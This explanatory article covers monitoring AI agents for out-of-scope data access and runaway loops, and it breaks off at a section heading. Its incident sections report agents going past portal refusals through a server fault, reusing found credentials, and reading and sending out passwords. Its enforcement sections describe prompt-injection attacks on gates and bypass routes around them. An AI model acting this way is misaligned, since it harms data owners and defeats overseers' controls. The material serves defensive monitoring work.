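# Monitoring AI systems for out-of-scope data access and runaway loops

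## What counts as out-of-scope access, and what counts as a runaway loop?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. Companies use agents to answer customers or repair software, and give them access to databases, mailboxes and payment systems to do so. Monitoring an agent means checking the records of its actions, during the work or afterwards, for signs of trouble. Two problems are easy to miss in those records. In out-of-scope access, an agent reads data that nobody meant it to read. In a runaway loop, it keeps calling models and tools long after it has stopped making progress. Neither is simple to define, because an agent that is working properly also fetches data and runs in a loop.

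### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes apart the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same steps:

1. A request arrives. The agent program combines it with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The program sends all of this text to the language model. This is a model call.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run an outside operation such as a database query, a file read or an email.
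4. The program runs the operation and adds the result to the history.
5. The program sends the longer history back to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 3 until the model returns an answer without a tool call.

A run is everything the agent does for one request, from the first model call to the last, and a trace is the linked record of all the calls and results in it. Runs vary enormously in length. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation of a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, walks through a small code repair that takes four rounds, while Bolin notes that one request to Codex could set off hundreds of tool calls. (The word "turn" is a trap here. Anthropic counts each round trip as a turn, and in Codex a turn is the whole journey from request to answer, so "fifty turns" is one long run in the first vocabulary and fifty requests in the second.)

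An agent's run normally ends when the model stops calling tools, and it may have no other stopping condition. In Anthropic's agent SDK, the caps on rounds and spending both default to "No limit", although Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production.

The agent program, not the model itself, accesses the database, using a credential such as a key or a login that the database checks. The agent can use an identity of its own or act "on behalf of" a user. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations should manage both arrangements in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), a post from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes agents that in practice run on shared credentials, inherited permissions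 or access delegated by whoever created them. The account named in the access log may then stand for a person, an agent or several agents at once.

Booth and colleagues also leave open how to give an agent "least privilege", meaning only the access its job requires, when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. Somebody has to set the permissions before the first request arrives, so they will probably be wider than any single request needs.

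### Three scopes

For example, a customer named Ana might tell an online shop's AI support agent that order 4471 arrived broken and ask for a refund. The agent has tools for looking up orders and accounts and for issuing refunds, and its credential gives it access to the shop's whole customer database.

The permitted scope is what the agent's credential allows it to reach, which here is every record on every customer. The policy scope is what the shop has approved for the agent. In this example, that covers the orders and payments of customers who have written to support, but not the passport scans that the shop keeps in the same database for age checks. The task scope is what the agent needs for the current request, which is Ana's account, order 4471 and the payment for it.

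*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) arranges the two outer boundaries in the same way: a policy for a particular agent may narrow what the data's owner has granted, while the credential limits what can execute. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that probe clients' computer systems for weaknesses, offers a usable definition of task scope. One standing policy covers every job, and the user's request adds which machines, techniques and data are in bounds for that job. Both constraints apply at once, so the same call can be allowed in one run and a violation in another.

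If $C$, $O$ and $T$ are the sets of accesses inside the permitted, policy and task scopes, then an access $a$ is in order only when

$$a \in C \cap O \cap T.$$

The data a request calls for and the data the policy permits may only partly overlap. For example, Ana might ask for the delivery driver's home address, which the policy withholds.

Now suppose the agent queries the staff payroll system, which its credential doesn't cover. The query is outside the permitted scope, so the system refuses it and, if logging is on, writes an "access denied" entry. Suppose instead that the agent opens Ana's passport scan to check the spelling of her name. The shop never approved this, but the credential covers it, so the database returns the scan and the log shows a successful read. Or suppose the agent opens an order from another customer, Ben, who complained about the same product last week. The policy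 allows the agent to read Ben's orders because he also wrote to support, but Ana's refund didn't require it. The log again shows a successful read, and nothing in that entry distinguishes it from the lookup of order 4471.

So normally only a breach of the permitted scope produces a denial, and that denial records a failed attempt in which no data moved. (If a database fault let the payroll query through, there would be no denial either.) A policy that exists only in a document produces no denials, but an organization can add a policy gate, a check outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs. It can then log the gate's refusals too.

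An agent's policy scope depends on more than its list of approved tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes which tools an agent has from whether it may make a particular call, with those values, in that context. For example, a support agent with permission to issue refunds may still lack permission to send a given amount to a given account.

The task scope is the hardest of the three to write down. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derives it from the agent's instructions, the request and the full list of tools, without using anything that happens during the run. The scope includes only the tools that the objective plausibly needs. It fixes an argument only where the objective determines the value, and leaves open any value that the agent must first look up. For Ana's refund,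 the order number would be fixed at 4471, but her internal account number would stay open because her message does not contain it. An agent that picked up Ben's account number by mistake would therefore still be within this scope. People can also disagree about what a task covers. For example, a human support worker might well have looked at Ben's complaint to see whether the product had a known defect.

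The Cloud Security Alliance uses "scope violation" for any case where an agent exceeds the boundaries of its task, authority or access. The term works as a general warning, but a count of scope violations can mix harmless refused queries with successful reads of passport scans.

### The forms of a runaway loop

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an "infinite agentic loop" as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or further agents without an effective stopping condition. The important word is "effective". A bound is a limit on steps, time, depth, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or money that ends a run whatever the model outputs. The ordinary ending, in which the model stops asking for tools, is not a bound in this sense, since it depends on the very output that may have gone wrong. A runaway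 loop is a run that lacks an effective bound and also makes no progress. It takes several forms:

- Exact repetition. The agent looks up order 4471, gets the same answer and looks it up again.
- Alternation between states. The agent marks Ana's ticket "awaiting payment", finds no payment, marks it "open", and starts over. No two neighbouring calls are alike.
- Unbounded retry. The refund service returns an error and the agent tries again, with no cap on attempts.
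- Fan-out. The agent splits its task into subtasks and hands them to other agents, which split them further.
- Two agents answering each other. The shop's agent thanks the courier's agent, which replies, which calls for a reply.
- Endless text generation. The model keeps producing text inside a single model call. This one fits the definition badly, because the number of calls stays at one. A limit on steps never comes into play, and only a limit on tokens, time or money ends it.

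For the first five, Hou and colleagues searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them. The largest groups were retries without a bound (17), repeated tool calls without a bound (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). These are places in the code where a run could go on indefinitely, so the count doesn't measure how often runs actually do. The search also excluded, by design, any lack of progress that can't be seen from the code alone. Such a search may miss an agent that moves Ana's ticket back and forth between two valid states.

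A long task can repeat the same tool call many times without being a runaway loop. If the shop asks an agent to check a year of refunds for duplicates, it may fetch four hundred pages of transactions with the same tool, and a monitor that counts identical tool names could flag this as a loop. But the page number changes with each call, and fewer refunds remain unchecked. Hou and colleagues filter out cycles of this kind, such as paging through results or reading from a stream, before they look for missing bounds. Open-ended requests are harder to judge. Anthropic gives the example of "improve this codebase", which can keep an agent without limits running for a long time. There is always something left to improve, and whether the fortieth change counts as progress depends on what the user wanted.

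A stalled run is still open but has stopped producing events, perhaps because the refund service accepted a call and never answered. A loop usually keeps adding events to the trace, so the two are easy to tell apart. The exception is endless text generation. If the program records a model call only when the call finishes, a model that has been writing for an hour looks exactly like one that has hung.

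### Why one monitor watches for both

Out-of-scope access and runaway loops belong together, although different departments usually handle data protection and cloud bills. This is partly because both exceed what the system was granted, whether that is data or time, computing power or money. The individual steps can also all look normal in both cases. Looking up Ben's order is a valid call, and so is looking up Ana's for the fortieth time. The problem is visible only when someone compares the call with the request or with earlier calls, and the same trace contains the request and the calls.

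Out-of-scope access and runaway loops can also lead to each other. When Anthropic's kit denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically either tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Repeated attempts can turn into a retry loop, or they can lead the model to another tool that returns the same data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case involving both. A small coordination flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand off vague subtasks until the traffic strains the system. While the system is degraded, one agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, and the episode ends with access to sensitive data.

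The harm differs, however. Hou and colleagues list the effects of their 68 failures as running up costs, tying up the model, filling its context window (the maximum text it can handle at once) and exhausting the rate limits of outside tools, but they don't list disclosure of data. A loop can do damage without breaching confidentiality, for instance by paying Ana's refund several times, but that damage usually builds up call by call, which leaves some time to intervene. A single read of a passport scan can be a serious breach, and it is over before any count or average changes.

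### Four causes

Suppose the trace shows that the agent received Ben's passport scan while working on Ana's refund. There are at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

The permission itself may be too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations often make this mistake at the design stage, and gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not only those of the users who ask it. A broad permission seldom causes an out-of-scope read by itself, but it determines how much data the system can reach when something else goes wrong.

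The agent may have overreached on its own, taking a step that served the goal but that nobody had approved. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. This case involved altering records, not accessing data, but an agent that opens Ben's file because it might help with Ana's would be making the same kind of error.

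A third possibility is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. In the threat model that Mellafe Zuvic uses, the attacker controls content, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket, but not code. The agent becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. This misuse is hard to detect because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, the resulting audit logs "appear legitimate" and delay detection.

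Finally, a software fault can cause out-of-scope access. For example, the agent correctly requests Ana's account, but an error in the lookup tool makes it return Ben's file. The model did nothing wrong, and a monitor that checks only the agent's requests will miss the fault because it appears only in the result.

Loops have similarly mixed origins. A missing permission can set off retries, an agent can keep polishing work that was already good enough, and Hou and colleagues assume that an outsider's input may provoke repeated calls. But in all 68 of their confirmed cases, the code lacked a strong bound on the repeated path, so nothing in the program guaranteed that the loop would end, whatever its cause.

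## What has gone wrong so far, and who noticed?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into the internal files of an Australian government website. Nobody in the government knew until September. The case is unusually well documented because a minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. Most other cases have weaker evidence, and for some the only source is a single company that sells monitoring software.

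### The Medicare statistics portal

The website is a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. The agent first used it as researchers do, to get aggregated figures, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the tabled documents, begins slightly earlier, with the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to the portal, and when the portal also blocked its access to certain information, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. This happened between about 4 and 5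 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so press reports give both dates.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, but Australian ministers also described the impact as relatively minor.

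The agent went outside its permitted scope, since nobody had given it a credential for those files. In the example of Ana's refund, a query to the payroll system ended with a refusal, but here the agent got past the refusals through a fault in the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was clearly being blocked and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The refusals were a warning sign on the Australian side, but if the portal logged them, nobody acted on them, even though Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

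OpenAI was better placed than Services Australia to see the problem. Services Australia could see only what happened on its own portal, but a trace of the run would have shown the refusal at the Institute, the refusals at the portal and the successful access in order. OpenAI found the incident only in a later review of what it called "misaligned model activity", which it started after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. By 12 August, 54 days after the portal breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it.

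OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. The message sat there for almost 36 hours until staff did their daily inbox check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Faster detection at OpenAI would have shortened only the first part of this delay.

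### Exposed credentials in India

The Australian agent had to exploit a fault in a server. In India, agents got in with working credentials that other people had left unsecured.

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory called "AI Agents as Attack Vectors". Part of it concerns criminals who use AI tools, and the rest describes agents under research and evaluation that went beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. According to ETV Bharat's report on the advisory, *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials and connection settings exposed in application configurations and public code repositories, and through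 cloud roles with overly broad permissions.

According to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*, none of the affected organisations detected the access on their own. In every case, the company that provided the model found it in an internal review and disclosed it. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*, writes that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware of the access, but the other press accounts agree that none detected it. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* notes that Indian organisations must report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, so the deadline did not start while the access went undetected.

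CERT-In did not name the organisations, developers or models in its advisory, or disclose how many organisations or records were involved, as Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes. An unnamed senior official told The Indian Express that the models were from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The official described two cases. In one, agents working with information from an American company ended up in the systems of an IT services firm in Noida that did backend work for it. In the other, agents came across an enterprise's passwords in plain text. The official thought the damage was relatively limited because the AI companies had raised the alarm in time.

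When an agent uses a credential it found, the access falls outside what the agent was granted, because nobody issued it that credential. Yet the database accepts the key and logs a successful read, just as it did when Ana's agent opened Ben's order. An alarm that depends on failed logins won't go off, but a successful login usually leaves an entry with a time and a network address, which a defender can compare with the credential's normal use. Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, which sells security products, therefore overstated the problem when he told Aryan that such an intrusion is "invisible to any security measures". According to Mint, the agents recovered the same exposed credential more than once and reused it in separate operations, so the defenders had more than one chance to spot it.

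CERT-In's finding shows that model providers' reviews turned up accesses that the affected organisations' own monitoring had missed. It doesn't show that organisations never detect such accesses, because these cases reached the agency through the providers' disclosures. An organisation that had caught an agent itself might have blocked it and reported an ordinary intrusion, without learning that a model was behind it. The finding also doesn't show how many accesses both the providers and the organisations missed.

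### A password file, read ten times

In both government cases, the agent belonged to an outside company. The next case involves a company's own coding assistant. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells a product for monitoring how staff use AI. The company is anonymous, and the account has not been independently confirmed.

As TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* retells it, a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed changes to some software. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that held an access token for GitLab, a service for storing code. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an external AI service each time.

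Then the AI system encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It instead retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs on the machine share, often including passwords), which exposed more credentials. In one session, its output included the sentence "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", along with advice to replace them.

These two steps need different explanations. In the 10 reads, the assistant was following its instructions, but someone had stored the one token it needed beside several things it didn't need. A log of file names would show an approved file each time, so a monitor would have had to examine what each read returned to find the problem. The search through the environment variables looks more like overreach, because when the expected file was gone, the assistant took a much broader step that nobody had asked for.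 That step would also have been easier to spot, because it was a new kind of action.

NordLayer's product observed the session in which the assistant admitted the leak. The reads continued for three weeks, but TechRadar doesn't report when the company itself found out, so the time to detection is unknown.

NordLayer describes another incident in which a person contributed to the problem. An employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from the company's internal documentation, but the official connection did not allow it. The employee asked whether a new access token would work instead, and it did. A monitor on the official connection alone would have recorded the refusal but not the access through the token.

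### Two loops and their bills

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had used OpenAI's Codex for months at low cost. In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), he describes finding, after two weeks in Europe, that OpenAI was repeatedly charging him $5, on some days more than 20 times. About a month earlier, a software glitch had erased his Codex chats. He reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project, and the agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly. It was running on a computer at home that he could reach only remotely, and he wasn't checking it because his connections abroad were poor.

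The total came to just under $500, or nearly a hundred charges if all of them were for $5. Albergotti had prepaid credit, which would normally act as a bound. But he had allowed the account to top itself up and had never set a limit on how often. Each top-up removed the bound again. The charges were also the only signal that reached him, and a single $5 charge looks harmless. (Codex told him that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally". A model's explanation of an earlier run is weak evidence of what caused it, and he published no trace.)

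Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a report by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to the article's one sentence on the case, an accounting agent entered a runaway loop, made more than 15,000 high-cost calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted active business transactions.

It is unclear whether this happened to a real company. Help Net Security calls it a "case study" and says the report draws on observations by Mandiant and Google's threat researchers, which would fit a real incident. But it names no company, gives no date and doesn't say who stopped the agent. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes further details to the same report: a global financial services provider, a corrupted value in a ledger, a formatting tool that failed,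 and an agent that kept trying to correct the record. Churchill writes for a firm that runs its own agents, and his post comments on the case without adding evidence that it occurred.

The figures are also a little odd, since they work out to an average of about $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. An agent could hardly keep up that pace if it waited for each expensive model response before making the next call. The calls may have run in parallel, or many of them may have gone to some other paid service. Until a first-hand account gives the details, the case is best treated as an illustration of how fast costs can grow.

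Even a genuine spike of this size may not come from a loop. In November, Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reported on criminals who use stolen keys to run AI models at a victim's expense. In one case, a supplier to a service that resells such access made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. On the bill, that would look much like a runaway agent. The victim would have to match the calls to its own agents' runs to tell the difference. Calls that match no known run suggest a stolen key, in which case revoking the key is more useful than halting an agent.

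Many security teams may not be ready to make that comparison. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026 edition) says that teams in the company's workshops often lacked a basic understanding of AI components and of which behaviours to monitor. Mandiant sells these workshops, and its clients are not a random sample, but the observation fits the cases above.

### What the surveys count

A handful of incidents can't show how common the problem is. Several surveys seem to, and their numbers are high.

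In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations said their agents exceed permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said they never do. The post announcing the results doesn't explain the other 39%. It also reports that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past 12 months. The post doesn't give the survey's sponsor, sample size or question wording.

Security Arsenal's *65% of Enterprises Report AI Agents Acting Beyond Intended Scope* (2026) cites a higher figure from a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). It takes the figure from a magazine's report of the survey and, again, gives no sponsor, sample or question wording. Security Arsenal, which sells security testing and monitoring, concludes that out-of-scope behaviour is "the norm, not the exception".

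That conclusion doesn't follow, because the survey counts companies and not runs. Suppose a company makes $n$ agent runs, and each goes out of scope with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the company sees at least one such run, if it notices every one, is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If all companies were alike, 65% of them would answer "yes" when this expression equals 0.65. That takes about one bad run in 96 if each company has done 100 runs, but only about one in 9,500 if each has done 10,000. So the same 65% could come from error rates that differ by a factor of about a hundred, and a company that runs its agents enough times will eventually answer "yes" even if bad runs are rare.

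Companies notice only a fraction $d$ of such runs, so the chance of a "yes" falls to $1-(1-dp)^n$. When $d$ is zero, every company truthfully reports that it has never seen a violation. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory could have said the same about these incidents before the model providers contacted them. The 8% who told the Cloud Security Alliance that their agents never exceed permissions may include both the companies with the tightest controls and those with no monitoring. A company that improves its monitoring could also look worse in next year's survey.

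"Scope violation" is a broad term, which adds to the uncertainty. The Cloud Security Alliance's example is a procurement agent that was supposed to suggest vendors but emailed one of them for a quote. "An incident involving an AI agent" is even broader, since an agent can be involved in an incident without causing it.

The Cloud Security Alliance also reports that 58% of respondents need five hours or longer to detect and respond to incidents. This figure combines detection time with response time, and respondents can only time the incidents they eventually found. Services Australia, for example, could not have given any figure for the breach of its portal until OpenAI's email arrived 83 days later.

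Estimating an incident rate would require a count of all runs, a fixed definition of a violation, and a careful check of a random sample of runs, including those that raised no alarm. The published survey figures provide none of these. They show little more than that many companies believe they have seen an agent overstep.

### The cases compared

The delays below run from the first known access or call.

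| Case and source | Task | Boundary crossed | Reached or spent | Who noticed, and after how long | Signal missing or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal (Information Age) | Research medical spending | Permitted scope, through a server fault | Internal program files, settings and file names; one test file written | OpenAI, in a review, within 54 days; it emailed Services Australia after 83 | Refusals before the successful access |
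| Indian organisations (Mint) | Research and evaluation online | Assigned task, often with found credentials | Business records, including personal data; amount undisclosed | Model providers, in internal reviews; delay undisclosed | Unusual use of valid credentials |
| Password file, a vendor's account (TechRadar) | Examine software changes | Task scope | Production passwords and other credentials, sent to an external AI service | NordLayer's product observed it; reads continued for three weeks | Passwords in the contents of an approved file |
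| Codex loop (Albergotti) | Revive a lost project | No limit on automatic top-ups | Just under $500 | The user, from the charges, within about a month | Repeated $5 charges |
| Accounting agent, unconfirmed (Help Net Security) | Accounting work | No effective bound | About $50,000; business transactions disrupted | Not stated; the calls took less than an hour | Rate of calls and spending |

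## What can access control prevent, and what does it leave to monitoring?

The coding assistant in NordLayer's account read a file that held production passwords as well as the one token it needed. A monitor might have caught this, but the company could also have applied the principle of least privilege and kept the passwords where the assistant couldn't reach them. To apply this principle to an agent, an organisation has to decide whose authority the agent uses, what that authority covers and how long it lasts.

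### Whose authority the agent uses

Suppose the shop has three agents, one for support, one for late deliveries and one for monthly reports. All three log in to the customer database through one service account, an account for programs rather than people. The account needs enough access for the most demanding job, so the delivery agent can read everything the reporting agent can. The database can't enforce a rule that only the support agent may open payment records, because every query arrives under the same name. If one of the agents opens Ben's passport scan, the access log doesn't show which agent did it or whose request it was handling. The shop also can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the other two. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that attackers can steal keys when organisations share them among agents, never change them or protect them poorly.

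Giving each agent its own identity solves most of this, but the database still has no way to check that the support agent is working for Ana. For that, the agent needs delegated authority, which Booth and colleagues propose to build on OAuth. In this existing standard, a server issues a digital pass, called a token, and the system holding the data checks it. A good token for Ana's refund would identify Ana and the support agent, cover only her account and orders, and expire after a few minutes. This would bring the agent's permitted scope closer to its task scope, so the database would refuse a request for Ben's order.

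Delegation helps less when the user has broad access. An agent that acts with a shop manager's rights can open every customer's file. It's safer to require that both the user and the agent have permission for each action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because the system checks only the agent's rights. If the system had also checked the user's rights, it would have blocked the deletion.

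A short expiry time limits the damage from outdated permissions. In another of the agency's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on authorisation decisions made and stored at start-up. After an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions because nothing rechecks the permission.

Standards for agent identity and authorization are unfinished. Booth and colleagues ask, for example, what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources into an answer that the user isn't entitled to see. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and lists a summary of the comments but no draft project description yet.

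### The confused deputy

A valid identity doesn't protect against the confused deputy problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy named in 1988. In this problem, a program uses its own authority on something that somebody else chose. For example, someone might put a fake note from the finance department in a support ticket, asking for the refund to go to a different account. The agent then calls the refund tool with that account number. The agent has a valid credential and permission to use the tool, and the number has the right format, but nothing has checked whether this account should receive the money.

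Mellafe Zuvic looked for that missing check in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to its payment services. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none compared the values in each call with a policy before running it. (The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers.) Developers can add such a check themselves. Stripe's keys can also restrict what an agent does, but they can't restrict which customer or amount a permitted payment call names. A rule that denies every unlisted tool is still useful, but it can't stop this refund, because the refund tool is on the list.

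### A policy gate, check by check

ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic published in June 2026, is a policy gate that fills this gap. It runs between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in the decision. Suppose the support agent proposes a $40 refund to Ana's card. The gate makes its checks in a fixed order and denies the call at the first failure:

1. Is the tool governed? The policy must have an entry for the refund tool. This excludes misspelled tool names and any tools that the model has discovered by itself.
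2. Are the argument values allowed? The policy can list the permitted values of an argument. Here, the destination must be Ana's card.
3. Is the amount within range? It must be an ordinary finite number between zero and a ceiling, say $100. An earlier version only asked whether the amount was too high, and so let through the special value "not a number", which is never greater than anything.
4. Is the call protected against repetition? For a tool that changes something, the policy can require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The key has to come from the trusted program and not from the model.
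5. Otherwise, deny. Only a call that passes every check goes through, and an error inside the gate also counts as a denial.

The policy has to come from outside the model. If the agent could add an account to the approved list because an email described it as verified, the same email could corrupt both the agent's call and the check on that call. The shop can use Ana's login identity to look up her card details in its payment records, but it can't safely take them from the model's summary of her ticket.

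In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's normal code made an unauthorised payout, and ScopeGate denied the same call at the second check. The gate also denied 48 prepared variations and 29 attempts by a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The gate's own developer ran these tests, which were small, and ten calls give little evidence of how often the gate would block legitimate work. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

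The fourth check can stop a loop from paying Ana forty times, but only if the program reuses the same key for each retry and the payment service recognises the duplicates. ScopeGate itself only requires that a key be present. The check also doesn't stop an agent from repeatedly looking up order 4471; preventing that requires limits on steps and spending. ScopeGate checks each call separately, so ten different refunds of $90 would all pass a ceiling of $100.

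### Rules that keep count

To limit the total, a gate has to keep a record of earlier calls. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a monitor that do this. In its main example, an agent must look up Alice's address and send her the public parts of a private report, only once. Text the agent reads may instruct it to send the whole report, use another address or send the report again.

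Each permission in Agenra has a quota of one use by default. The monitor deducts the use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, since an email may have gone out even when the mail server reports an error. Alice's address isn't known in advance, so the policy leaves a slot for it, and only one designated lookup can fill that slot. If a later lookup returns a different address, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task.

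The monitor also records where each value came from. It can require that the email's text come directly from the tool that removes confidential fields, in which case it rejects identical text from any other tool. If the agent mixes public and confidential text, the result counts as confidential. A person can also approve one exact call, but the approval works only once and doesn't cover an edited version.

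With rules like these, the shop could allow one refund, and only to the payment account that its order system returned for order 4471. That is close to the task scope of Ana's request. But the shop's software has to turn her message into such a policy before the agent starts, and Shivakumar and colleagues do not cover how to infer a user's intent automatically.

They proved properties of the monitor's core in Lean, a system in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. For example, within one task the agent can never use a permission more often than its quota allows. The proofs hold only if the application supplies several things correctly:

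- Each tool does only what its description declares. When the researchers registered a tool that deleted more than its description stated, the monitor allowed the undeclared deletion.
- The labels on data sources are right, and the designated directory returns the correct address. If an attacker has altered the directory, the monitor will follow the rule and approve the wrong recipient.
- Every relevant call goes through the monitor, one at a time, and the surrounding Python code passes it on unchanged.
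- The policy contains every requirement that matters. An early version of the report policy had no rule about where the text came from, so the agent could send Alice any public content.

A proof about the monitor can't reveal a false description or a missing rule. To find either, someone has to compare what the tools did with what the policy's author meant.

### A test of enforcement outside the model

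In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested what a gate stops when a model has already accepted a planted instruction. The results below come from an October revision, which corrects several headline claims in the August version.

Leong tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on file management in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Before each of the relevant trials, the surrounding program issued a token that allowed deletions only in one temporary folder. The model never saw the token. When it asked to delete something, the gate checked the requested file path against that folder. Permitted calls deleted real files, and Leong compared the directory before and after each trial, so the results don't depend on the gate's messages. After a denial, the model could try again, up to three model calls in total.

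The planted requests reached the model in records with valid signatures, as if a trusted program had unknowingly signed an attacker's text. In other trials, run for comparison, the files' owner had approved the deletions.

| Requested deletion | Trials | Attempts | Trials in which files were deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, outside the folder | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| Planted, outside the folder by an indirect path | 72 | 55 | 0 |
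| Planted, inside the folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |
| Approved by the owner, inside the folder | 150 | Not stated | 120 |

The zeros are expected from the gate's design. They show that the check worked on the requests these models wrote, but they don't measure resistance to an attacker who studies the gate. In 34 attempts, the path looked as if it lay inside the folder but led outside it through a link. The gate resolved the link and refused each time, whereas a simpler check that Leong ran alongside for comparison would have allowed all 34. Nobody has independently replicated the experiment, and Leong has not released the code or data with the revision.

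The gate offered little protection inside the folder. The planted deletion went through in 74% of trials and the approved one in 80%. Some deletions failed because a limit on output length cut Claude off. With a higher limit, the figures were 86% and 96%. The gate could not distinguish the two kinds of request because both named files that the token covered.

Access control can enforce the permitted scope and any part of the policy or task scope that someone can write down as a rule, but it can't determine whether a permitted call belongs to the task. A narrower token would help, since a token for one file protects all the others, but the shop often can't know in advance which files a cleanup will involve. Monitoring then has to check whether the calls that the rules allow belong to the task. It also has to catch faults that appear only in a result, such as when the lookup tool returns Ben's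 file, because checks on requests can't detect them.

Enforcement also has to cover every route to the data. In Leong's trials, Gemini three times called a code-execution tool that the gate didn't govern. The sandbox had no such tool and ran nothing, but in a real system the call could have bypassed the gate. ScopeGate would deny the call at its first check. This matters because a blocked agent may look for another way to finish its task. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, as Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports. Some of the tasks were misconfigured, and when agents couldn't solve them as intended, they tried other methods, including some outside the scope of the test.

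### Why an instruction is not a boundary

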